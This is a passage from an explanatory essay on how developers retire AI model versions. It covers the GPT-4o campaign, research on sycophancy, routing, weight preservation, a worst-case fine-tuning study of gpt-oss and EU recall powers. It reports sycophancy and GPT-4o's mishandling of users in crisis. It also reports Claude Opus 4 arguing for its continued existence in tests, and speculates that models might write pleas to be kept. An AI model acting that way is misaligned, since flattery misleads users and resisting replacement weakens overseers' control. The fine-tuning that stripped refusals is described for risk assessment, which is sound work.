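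The coalition has a good case on those three dangers. More capable open-weight models were already available by the summer of 2026, so GPT-4o would have added little for an attacker. But the ratings do not cover flattery, emotional dependence or the handling of a suicidal user, the faults that made the model notorious. The choice of version makes this worse, because OpenAI probably returned to the late March 2025 version when it withdrew the April update, and the version it returned to was also sycophantic.

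On 7 October, a long-standing supporter who posts on X as BlueBeba published the latest proposal, "GPT-4o archival open weights". BlueBeba wants OpenAI to adopt an archiving policy for retired models and to publish GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence. The proposal does not ask for the training data, the training methods or OpenAI's internal tools. BlueBeba also complains that OpenAI considers the model too old to offer but too valuable to release. Since others would run the model, OpenAI would not have to pay to keep it in service.

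OpenAI could not object in principle to publishing weights, because it had released its gpt-oss models two days before it first removed GPT-4o. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025). It had designed those models for release, but it built GPT-4o to run behind its own safeguards.

量子位 describes the campaign's demands as shrinking over time, from restoring the model, to releasing its weights, to not deleting it. The demands did become less expensive for OpenAI, since releasing the weights costs far less than running a service for years. But releasing them would be a much bigger step than restoring the model to ChatGPT, because OpenAI could never withdraw them.

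GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT only because users pressed OpenAI to keep it, and OpenAI could still withdraw it, as it did in February. If the same pressure persuaded OpenAI to publish the weights, the model would also persist as Stable Diffusion 1.5 has, through copies that other people hold. OpenAI would then no longer know how many people were using it, and could not give even a figure as vague as 0.1%.

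A release would have benefits too. Researchers could study the version that the lawsuits are about, which OpenAI no longer sells to them. Somebody could also train the sycophancy out of GPT-4o, as Perplexity did with R1's censorship, but many users would probably ignore the repaired version, since they already turned down a corrected model from OpenAI.

The coalition's smaller request would avoid most of these dangers. If OpenAI promised to keep the weights but not publish them, it could still give researchers controlled access, or bring the model back later if it changed its mind. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It went further with Claude Opus 3, keeping it available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026. OpenAI had not replied to the campaign's requests by 11 October,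 according to 量子位.

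## Why users ask for old versions, and how this shapes new ones

People pressed OpenAI to keep GPT-4o for different reasons. Some had lost what they regarded as a companion, and some had built their work around its writing style. Others resented having no say or thought GPT-5 was worse. A developer can meet some of these demands without keeping the flawed behaviour. Longer notice may satisfy a novelist who needs time to adapt to a new model, but a person who misses being agreed with wants the behaviour that OpenAI was trying to remove.

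### Reasons in the #keep4o posts

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 381 accounts on X. The posts date from 6 to 14 August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and then brought it back. Two people read every post and noted which of ten kinds of dependence on the model it expressed, if any. About 27% of the posts showed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% showed reliance on it as a tool ("instrumental dependency" in Lai's terms), and about 6% showed both.

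Most of the posts classed as instrumental dependency were not about work. Only 55 posts, or 3.7% of the total, mentioned getting more done or automating tasks. Most of the others appear to be among the 143 posts in which users wrote that GPT-4o made them feel confident, validated or understood. Some of these users may have felt understood because the model remembered their projects, which a corrected model can also do, and others because it agreed with them. Lai's categories do not separate these two groups.

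Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, classified them. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for opposing changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The last column matches Wu's categories to the four motives.

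| Reason | Posts | Share of posts giving a reason | Closest motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 8,403 | 36.7% | Attachment |
| Style and quality of replies | 7,002 | 30.6% | Attachment or a worse successor |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 6,691 | 29.2% | Loss of choice |
| No equivalent alternative | 6,448 | 28.2% | A worse successor |
| Public value and ethics | 5,763 | 25.2% | None of the four |
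| Personal support and shared history | 2,597 | 11.4% | Work or attachment |
| Other | 365 | 1.6% | |

The motives overlap a good deal. Wu's "personal support" includes help with work, study and creative projects, and 63% of the posts that mentioned such support also mentioned trust or the relationship.

Many campaigners wanted more than the model's return. In 46% of the 27,560 posts that contained a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. In 42% they wanted access restored or continued, and in 20% they wanted more control over which model they used. Only 976 posts (3.5%) contained a request for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that covers fixed snapshots, open weights and running the model at home. Wu's collection ends before the formal request for the weights in July 2026, but it includes the weeks in February when petitions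 for their release were new.

Both studies count posts rather than people, so frequent posters count more. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts in Lai's sample, and the most active one wrote 79, while more than half of the accounts posted only once. Wu's accounts averaged almost ten posts each. Anyone who preferred GPT-5, or did not care, had no reason to use the hashtag, so neither study can show how common a motive was among GPT-4o's users. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, more than 100,000 for every account in Wu's collection. The sorting of posts is also uncertain. In a first check on 200 posts, five language models and one person agreed fairly well about the main reasons, but Wu has not yet checked the demands this way.

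People also choose which reasons to give in public. In November 2026 the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), which opposed OpenAI's plan to remove an older voice feature, asked supporters not to centre their messages on ChatGPT as a spouse, a romantic partner or their only companion. Its founder warned that such messages would steer the discussion towards AI safety, and encouraged supporters to write about work, accessibility and their subscriptions. If campaigners leave attachment out, counts based on their posts will understate how common it is.

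### Attachment to a companion

Users who saw GPT-4o as a companion often gave it a name, and many did not believe that another model could be the same character. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai contrasts them with users of the companion app Soulmate, some of whom tried to recreate their companion on another service after the app shut down. Few #keep4o posts described moving elsewhere, and only 2.3% of the posts Wu studied were mainly about alternatives, although some users tried to build imitations of GPT-4o at home.

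Much of what these users valued is harmless in itself, such as patience, comfort in a bad week and a history of shared conversations. Agreement is harder to assess, because a person who writes that GPT-4o never judged them may mean that it was kind about their mistakes or that it never pointed them out.

Warmth alone probably does not explain the loss. In Keeman and Keeman's tests, which did not cover flattery or a shared past, the newer models scored as high for empathy as GPT-4o did. Users may have missed the model's approval, their history with it or just its familiar way of speaking. A user who was content with a later model set to a friendly tone wanted warmth, but one who was still dissatisfied may have wanted either the approval or that particular character back.

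The companion app Replika offers an earlier comparison. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play from the app, shortly after Italy's data protection authority had ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to minors. According to research that Lai reviews, users saw the change as equivalent to their companion's death and felt betrayed by the company. In late March, Reuters reported that Luka had restored the feature, but only for people who had joined before 1 February.

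Replika's users were asking for the erotic role-play that the company had removed. Whether it was a flaw depends on the user, because an adult could choose it but a child should never have had it. The partial return did not address this difference, because eligibility depended on when users had joined, not on their age. OpenAI also restored GPT-4o to a limited group, its paying subscribers. Both companies returned the old behaviour to customers who were used to it, including those who were most attached and therefore most exposed to any dependence it encouraged.

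### Work built around one version

People who use a model for work have a more ordinary reason to resist change. One user told OpenAI that losing GPT-4o without notice was a huge blow to their creative business, in which the model had been a partner. According to Lai, such users had spent time learning the model's quirks and developing prompts that suited it, and that effort was wasted overnight.

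Companies that build software on a model have the same problem on a larger scale, and they deal with it by pinning. To pin a version, a developer writes the exact name of a dated snapshot into the software, so that the model cannot change until somebody edits the name. The developer then adjusts the prompts until that snapshot gives acceptable replies. Given the same prompts, another model might write longer answers, refuse a request the old one accepted, or return a table in a format that the next piece of software cannot read.

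Changing the model name takes a minute, but checking the results can take weeks. Suppose an insurer uses 30 prompts to process claims. To test a new model, it runs each prompt on 200 old claims, three times each because replies vary, and gets 18,000 replies. If automatic checks settle 95% of them and staff spend two minutes on each of the rest, one round of testing takes 30 hours of staff time. The insurer must then rewrite and retest the prompts that failed. These figures are invented, but the steps are typical, and the work gives the insurer no new feature to sell.

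The maker of an ordinary software API can often add a new function without breaking old requests. Wu cites research that recommends warning developers before removing a function and telling them what to use instead. A language model's developer can give the same warning but cannot promise that the replacement will behave identically, because a new version is meant to behave differently.

Usage records suggest that some customers do stay with the version they first adopted. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah, Clark and colleagues, 2025) found that about 40% of the OpenRouter customers who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it five months later, a much higher share than among customers who arrived later. For Claude, the fifth month fell after Anthropic had released a successor. These customers stayed even though OpenRouter's customers can switch more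 easily than most. But most had left by then, and OpenRouter's users abandoned Llama within months, so there too only a minority stay with one version.

Rapid retirements have made the work harder. 凤凰网's *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's decision to remove GPT-5.5 on 14 October 2026 from ChatGPT, its business version ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI had launched the model in April and offered no way to keep it, even on business plans. It pointed users to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who chose GPT-5.6 will have to move again 70 days later, on 23 December, when OpenAI retires that model too.

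凤凰网 adds that a forced move can raise a customer's bill as well as take up time for testing. Newer models generate more hidden reasoning before they answer, which uses more computing power, so a customer who was happy with a small, cheap model may end up paying for a bigger one. OpenAI's president had promoted GPT-5.5 at its launch as economical with computing power.

Customers who make this kind of request rarely want the flaw itself. The insurer would gladly use a model that was identical except for its faults. But a pinned version keeps its faults along with its format, and the insurer has less reason to want them corrected if it has already written workarounds for some of them. In a few businesses, the fault is part of the product. For example, the developer of a companion app whose character always takes the customer's side may see a new version that disagrees more as a worse component.

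### Losing the choice

Some campaigners cared more about who chose the model than about which model they got. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and called this a basic right. Of the posts Wu studied that gave users' rights as a reason, 34% gave no other reason, a higher share than for any other main reason. These users objected to losing the choice whether or not they were attached to GPT-4o or thought poorly of GPT-5.

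Lai suspected that the loss of choice had turned private disappointment into public protest, and tested this by searching the posts for particular phrases. Lai used one list of phrases to score how strongly each post complained of lost choice. Posts with no complaint scored 0, phrases like "suddenly changed" scored 1, phrases like "can't choose" scored 2, and language of force, such as "forced" or "yanked away", scored 3. A second list identified protest in terms of rights, with words such as "democracy" and "user control", and a third identified grief and betrayal.

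Of the posts that complained of lost choice in any way, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. The ratio is 1.85, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 1.28 to 2.68. Grief was not reliably more common in these posts, with a ratio of 1.44 and an interval of 0.91 to 2.28, which includes no difference. Almost all of the difference in rights language came from the strongest complaints (level 3), 51.6% of which used it. At level 2 the rate was 14.6%, no higher than among posts with little or no complaint.

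Psychologists would expect this. They call people's tendency to resist when somebody takes away a freedom "reactance", and they find that it is stronger when the threat is blunter. But the evidence here is thin. Level 3 contains only 31 posts, of which 16 used the language of rights, and a few prolific accounts could have written many of them. Lai kept the lists of phrases separate, but their meanings are similar. Someone who writes that OpenAI removed a model without consent is already close to claiming a right. The search also found only about a tenth of the posts that human readers had marked as complaining of lost choice. Lai treats the result as an association and the jump at level 3 as only suggestive.

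Users of ChatGPT's voice modes mainly demanded a choice. By the autumn of 2026, they could talk to ChatGPT aloud in three modes. InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026), a Ukrainian report, explains the differences. Standard passed speech through a chain of three models, from speech recognition to a synthetic voice, which made it slow. Advanced processed the sound directly but waited for the user to finish speaking. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time, and can make short remarks while the user is still talking.

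OpenAI had planned to switch off ChatGPT's Standard voice mode on 9 September 2025, but dropped the plan the next day after a wave of complaints. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged that the mode was special to many people. On 10 November 2026 the company announced that it would switch off both Standard and Advanced on 11 December. *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* (McNeal, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that nearly everyone who used voice had already moved to GPT-Live, and that voice use had almost doubled since GPT-Live's release. Advanced will remain for live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can handle them.

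The petitioners ask for Standard to remain next to the new mode, and say they do not want OpenAI to stop developing GPT-Live. They value Standard because it speaks at an even pace, gives detailed answers and does not interrupt. None of these qualities is a safety fault, and slow, predictable turns may well help a user with a disability. The group behind the petition is small. Its founder counts more than 1,100 members in a Reddit community, while more than 150 million people use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features, by OpenAI's figures. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* called the complainers small in number but vocal.

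Users who demand a choice of versions are not asking for the flaw, but if they can choose any version, they can choose the faulty one. OpenAI can still meet part of the demand. In nearly half of the posts Wu studied that made a demand, users wanted an explanation or some acceptance of responsibility, and a company can give both while it retires a model.

### The judgement that the successor is worse

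In August 2025, many users thought GPT-5 was less creative than GPT-4o, less sensitive to nuance and less reliable on complicated work. Others conceded that it was smarter but disliked its manner, and one told OpenAI that a lot of smart people were unpleasant too.

Users made a similar complaint in November 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6 on 23 December. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that the model's fans said its replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior. Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) also reported protests on X from people who were losing their favourite model. GPT-5.6 came after OpenAI had begun to train against sycophancy, so users can want to keep an old version even if it is less flattering than GPT-4o.

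Sometimes these users are right, because a new version can be worse at something that matters. In Keeman and Keeman's tests, GPT-5-mini was worse at leaving advice to professionals. Users were also right about the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Users can experience a correction as a decline. Wu found 5,746 posts, 21% of those with a demand, in which users asked OpenAI to stop or reverse changes to the model's behaviour. These changes included the safety system that moved sensitive conversations to other models, other safety measures, and limits on behaviour. In 39% of these posts the user also argued that GPT-4o had no equivalent, and in 30% the user praised its style or the quality of its replies. These posts are the closest either study comes to counting people who objected to the corrections, but some of the users may have been complaining about the safety system's false alarms, which are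 faults too.

### Do people prefer sycophantic replies?

If people like being flattered, some of them will sincerely judge a corrected model to be worse. Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating somebody.

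They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated those replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

A developer might judge a model by users' ratings, trust and return visits. In these experiments, all three were higher for the model that left people worse at dealing with their conflict. The participants could hardly have reported the harm, because people who have just become more certain that they are right do not feel harmed.

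The experiments recorded what people intended to do after a short exchange, so they do not show that anyone would stay with a flattering model for months or campaign to keep it. They also concerned personal conflicts, where nothing outside the conversation quickly proves the user wrong. The preference for flattery may well be weaker in technical work, because a programmer whose chatbot praises broken code finds out when the program fails.

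### From protest to training

In its January 2026 announcement of GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI wrote that feedback from the protest had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The first change came on 15 August 2025, eight days after GPT-5 launched, when OpenAI made the model warmer because users had found it too formal. It promised small touches such as "good question" without flattery, and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

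Users' preferences can shape a new model in several ways. Developers may train directly on ratings, as OpenAI did with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in April 2025. They may run A/B tests and release the version that people prefer. Or they may read the complaints and decide to make the next model friendlier, as OpenAI described doing in January. In the last case, the company need not use any individual user's rating and can check the model for sycophancy before release, but it is still changing the model in the direction that the people who complained wanted.

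People who stay with an old version are a self-selected group. Suppose 1,000 people try a flattering model, and 400 love it while 600 would rather have a frank one. If 500 of the 600 move to its successor, the old model is left with 400 admirers and 100 others. Its approval rate has risen from 40% to 80%, although the model has not changed. A developer that treated this group's praise as typical would misjudge what its users want.

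A developer could in principle make a model warm without making it flatter users, but Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found in *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic* that this is difficult. They further trained five language models, including GPT-4o, to give warmer and more empathetic replies. They then asked the original and warm versions questions on subjects such as medicine and conspiracy theories, where a wrong answer could do harm.

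The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. They more often promoted conspiracy theories, got facts wrong and gave bad medical advice. They were also more likely to confirm a user's mistaken belief, especially when the user sounded sad. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of ability, so a developer that relied on those tests would have missed the extra errors. When the researchers trained models to be colder by the same method, accuracy held up, which indicates that the warmth, rather than further training in general, caused the extra errors.

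These experiments show the effect of training for warmth alone. A developer can reward accuracy at the same time, and OpenAI says it scores replies for sycophancy during training. But unless the developer works to prevent it, granting users' requests for a kinder model will make the model less accurate, especially with users who are unhappy.

OpenAI's own figures don't settle whether making the model warmer did harm. On the company's test of emotional reliance, the version of 15 August 2025, which it had just made warmer, did far worse than the one that replaced it on 3 October. The extra warmth may have caused the low August score, but OpenAI's comparison left out the launch version of 7 August, which may have done just as badly. OpenAI corrected most of the failures this test measured within two months, while users were still asking for a warmer model.

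### Do well-liked models gain defenders?

These findings lend some support to the more troubling idea that users' fondness for a model can protect it from retirement, without any intent on the model's part. Training favours replies that users like, some users become attached to the resulting model, and they object when its developer tries to replace it. If their objections delay the replacement, or persuade the developer to copy the old manner into the new model, the trait that caused the attachment lasts longer. Sycophancy would then be an unusual fault, because it would make its own correction harder.

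GPT-4o, the obvious example, came back within days of its first removal and lasted another six months in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed seven other models from ChatGPT on the same day in August 2025, but the campaign that followed formed around GPT-4o. Replika restored erotic role-play for its existing users less than two months after removing it. If OpenAI keeps to its new retirement date for Standard voice, the feature will have lasted 15 months past the first one.

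But each of these cases has other explanations. GPT-4o had been the default for well over a year, so it probably had many more users than the models removed with it. OpenAI also gave no notice, and Lai's results suggest that the way a model is removed causes some of the protest. People defended Standard voice for its pace and GPT-5.6 for its quality, which implies that almost any widely used version will have defenders, whether or not it flatters its users.

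Users who defend an old version do not always succeed. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5 from every plan at once despite many comments under its announcement. It removed GPT-4o in February 2026, when the campaign to keep it was busiest and Wu's count of daily posts peaked. A developer that controls the servers can retire a popular model without anyone's agreement if it is willing to accept a few weeks of anger.

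Better evidence would separate users' affection for a model from its popularity. OpenAI could compare the models it has retired to see whether those with higher sycophancy scores drew more protest per user. It knows how many people used each version, but has published little beyond the 0.1% figure for GPT-4o. If protest depends only on the number of users, flattery doesn't add to it. A company's retirement dates could similarly show whether it keeps well-liked models available longer than their use and running costs would predict.

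An experiment could help show whether flattery makes users ask for old versions. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a flattering or a frank version of the same model for several weeks, announce that the version would soon be retired, and record how many people signed a petition or offered to pay to keep it. Cheng and colleagues found that participants were more willing to return to a sycophantic model, but nobody has shown that this preference leads people to campaign to keep one.

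It would also help to know what old models write to users about being retired. Lai and Wu both studied public posts, not the conversations behind them. A user might ask GPT-4o how it feels about being replaced, and a model inclined to agree could easily write a moving plea or draft the petition. This would not show that the model wanted to survive, but it would mean that its replies were prompting users to defend it, which is a stronger claim than that people liked it. Researchers can still put such questions to GPT-4o's 2024 snapshots and compare the answers with those of its successors, but they cannot test the 2025 version that most campaigners knew.

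The influence on later models may matter more than the extra months GPT-4o stayed in use, because retiring an old version does not remove a trait that later models have picked up. This influence is also the easiest part of the idea to check, since OpenAI could run the same sycophancy test on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A rise in sycophancy after August 2025 would suggest that the protest had brought some of it back, while a flat or falling score would suggest that OpenAI had given users the warmth without the sycophancy.

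## Ways to limit or end the use of an old version

A developer that has released a corrected version of a model still has to decide what to do with the old one. It can keep selling the old version, delete it, or choose one of several options in between. The table compares these options for a model whose weights have never left the developer's control.

| Option | Who can still meet the flaw | Who bears the cost | Can the developer undo it? |
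|---|---|---|---|
| Long notice before retirement | Every user until the end date | The developer, which runs two versions at once | Yes |
| Legacy access for paying or business users | Those users | The developer, and customers through their fees | Yes |
| Sending risky conversations to a newer model | People whose danger the system misses | Users whose harmless messages it diverts | Yes |
| Storing the weights without offering the model | Nobody outside the company | Users and researchers who lose the model | Yes |
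| Releasing the weights | Anyone who runs a copy or talks to one | Whoever runs the copies, and anyone they harm | No |
| Deleting the weights | Nobody | Users and researchers, permanently | No |

Only the last two are final. A developer that is unsure about either can store the weights and decide later.

### Notice and legacy access

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, compared with six months for most OpenAI models in the API. Anthropic gave 60 to 62 days' notice each of the five times it set a retirement date in 2026.

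How much notice a developer should give before retiring a model depends on the fault. Six months is reasonable for a model that formats tables badly, but it is a long time to keep offering one that mishandles suicidal users. A developer can also set different retirement dates for different channels, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT eleven months before the last snapshots are due to leave the API.

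An end date may not cover every place where a model runs. Anthropic's dates do not apply to Amazon Bedrock or to the Claude models that Google manages, because those services set their own schedules. A company that reads only Anthropic's page could think a model is no longer available when a cloud provider still sells it.

When a version's retirement date arrives, the developer can refuse requests, as Anthropic does, or pass them to a newer model. Make, whose customers link apps into automated workflows, warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would stop working. Refusing requests leaves customers to deal with the disruption, but it also exposes chatbots and plugins that nobody has touched for years. ChatGPT instead continues old conversations with a newer model, which is easier for users but riskier for a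 business that has not tested the replacement.

Some users want a version to stay available indefinitely. The petition *Anthropic: Consider giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 Legacy Status* asked Anthropic to honour its earliest retirement date of 29 September 2026 and its 60-day notice period, then to keep the model permanently, in a paid tier if necessary, or release it as open source. IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition* reports that people who regarded the model as a companion were sharing the petition, so GPT-4o is not the only model to which users have become attached. Anthropic gave notice on 30 September and retired the model from its API on 30 November, which met the first two requests but not the demand for a permanent version.

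OpenAI has offered some customers a temporary version of what the petitioners wanted. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, businesses and universities move to the newest models automatically, but an administrator can switch on selected older ones for a limited period while staff update their work. The older models then appear in the menu for everyone in that workspace. This limits how many people are exposed to the flaw, but an administrator accepts the risk for them, and at a university they may include students in distress. OpenAI's list of available models still included GPT-4o after the company had removed it from ChatGPT, according to the same help page.

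A developer could charge for an old model to recover the cost of running it. The price would not cover harm to the user, and the people most willing to pay may be those most attached to the model.

### Sending risky messages to another model

Routing keeps the old version available but sends the conversations where its faults are most dangerous to another model. On 2 September 2025, a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI's tests had shown that such models follow safety rules more consistently and are harder to trick into breaking them.

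By the end of the month OpenAI was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that it selects a model separately for each message, so the user's chosen model might write some replies in a conversation but not others. ChatGPT would name the model in use if the user asked.

Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader category than acute distress. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify users of a switch, and that one user's technical review found that it also diverted harmless personal messages and questions about the model's persona. The forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* reported that by October some diverted replies carried a note naming GPT-5.

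Even an accurate router will produce many false alarms, because few users are in danger. If a million people use ChatGPT in a week, about 1,500 of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent, at OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%. A router that catches 90% of those people and wrongly diverts 1% of everyone else would divert 1,350 people who needed it and 9,985 who did not, so almost nine in ten diversions would be false alarms. These error rates are hypothetical, but any router meant to detect something rare has this problem, and a broader trigger makes it worse.

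When OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit, it received more than 1,200 comments within hours, most sharply critical. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT had switched people to another model after they complained about work, wrote a romantic scene or described violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Commenters asked why ChatGPT had a model menu if the company could overrule their choice, and they wanted paying customers to be able to switch the router off. One Plus subscriber, in the forum post *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, objected to paying for GPT-4o without being able to keep a conversation on it. The Decoder notes that people who join such discussions are unusually engaged and that most ChatGPT users never change models.

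An off switch would remove the false alarms, but someone in a delusion could use it too. OpenAI would do better to narrow the trigger. It has a strong case for overriding a user's choice when the user may be about to come to harm, but not when the user is complaining about a manager.

The benefit of routing depends on how many of the relevant conversations the router catches and how much better the second model is. In self-harm conversations, the October GPT-5 gave 52% fewer bad replies than GPT-4o. If a router sent 90% of those conversations to the newer model, it would prevent about 47% of GPT-4o's bad replies on the subject, compared with 52% if every user moved to the new model. This assumes that the router doesn't systematically miss the worst conversations, which it may well do when users hide their distress. Routing therefore offers much of the safety of retirement while letting people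 keep the model they like, as long as they use it in ChatGPT. OpenAI can also change or remove the router at any time.

### Storing the weights

A company can retire a model without deleting it, and Caswell (2026) found in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that companies almost never delete retired models. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to preserve its released models, as well as any models in significant internal use from then on.

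Anthropic gave four reasons, all of them downsides of retiring models. Users who especially value an old model lose access to it, and researchers can no longer compare it with newer ones. The third reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it was about to be replaced, and it sometimes misbehaved when the scenario left it no ethical way to do so. Anthropic hopes to reduce such behaviour through training and by handling retirement in ways that models find less alarming. The fourth reason, which the company calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

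Keeping a model available costs more than storing it. Anthropic estimates that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number. Computers have to hold a model's weights in memory however few people use it, so a model with few users is expensive per reply.

Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights might not outlast the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggested that Anthropic also arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closes, until they are safe to release. Preservation may also matter in court, because if OpenAI deleted the 2025 version of GPT-4o, nobody could test the product blamed in several of the lawsuits.

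Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences it expresses, without promising to act on them. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then published guidance for those users.

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which paying users could still use after its retirement. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that developers can also apply to use the model through the API. The company gave Opus 3 a newsletter after its responses expressed an interest in sharing its "musings". Anthropic staff review the newsletter's essays but do not edit them. The company has not promised similar treatment for other models.

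Anthropic chose to keep Opus 3 available because many users and researchers loved it, and because it was the company's best-aligned model when it came out in March 2024. The company's announcement does not compare Opus 3 with newer models on safety. Affection is a poor reason to keep an old model, since it would also have favoured GPT-4o. A developer that wants to keep another old model available should first run its current safety tests on that model and publish the scores when it offers the model.

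### Decisions before an open release

A developer loses most of these options once it releases a model's weights openly, so it has to consider withdrawal beforehand. One method is staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step and stops if it finds a serious fault. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, publishing a small version in February 2019 and the largest in November.

A developer can also offer a new model through an API for several months and publish the weights only if no serious faults emerge. Ordinary use can then reveal faults while the developer can still roll the model back. People who need private copies have to wait, however, and restricted access can fail, as it did when LLaMA's weights leaked. One company's caution also does little to restrain others. Özcan and colleagues point out that there is no common standard, so one company can freely publish, with minimal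 evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

The other method is to test for the worst case. Testing a model as published measures how it behaves with its safeguards in place, but anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore argues that developers should also test the model with the changes that a hostile user could feasibly make.

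Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI before the release, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could train an existing model further but could not build one like it from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, further.

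First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it still answered difficult science questions about as well as before. Next they trained it in two dangerous fields. In biology, they trained it with a web browser on expert questions and on laboratory instructions containing deliberate errors. In cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles with the tools that professional testers use.

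They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions.

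Hacking practice barely helped the retrained model. It still performed worse than o3, and no model in the comparison could break into the simulated networks without hints. The retrained model's failures usually came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field, even after training with some of the best methods available. The results contributed to the decision to release the model.

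Wallace and colleagues gave particular weight to marginal risk because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene later. Marginal risk is what an attacker could do with gpt-oss that they could not already do with another model. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the hostile training, so the researchers judged the added danger to be small.

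Marginal risk can mislead if every developer relies on it. If ten developers in turn each release a model three points more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they have added thirty points. Wallace and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend considering total danger as well.

OpenAI's researchers did not give the rival open models the same hostile training as gpt-oss. This was a cautious choice because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But they used little training data and simple tools, and they acknowledge that a real attacker might get more out of the model. This limitation grows with time, because people can apply newer methods to the weights that OpenAI tested in 2025, and OpenAI cannot withdraw those weights.

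The study also covered only deliberate misuse, not flattery or how the model responds to a user in crisis. OpenAI could patch GPT-5's handling of crises, but it cannot patch private copies of gpt-oss. A developer planning an open release has good reason to test for these everyday faults as thoroughly as for weapons-related misuse.

### Legal powers in Europe, the United States and China

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission power over general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider meet its legal duties, reduce a serious risk that the Commission has found, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the last of these as the most extreme. Before making a request,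 the Commission can hold a formal dialogue in which the provider may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company that gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model.

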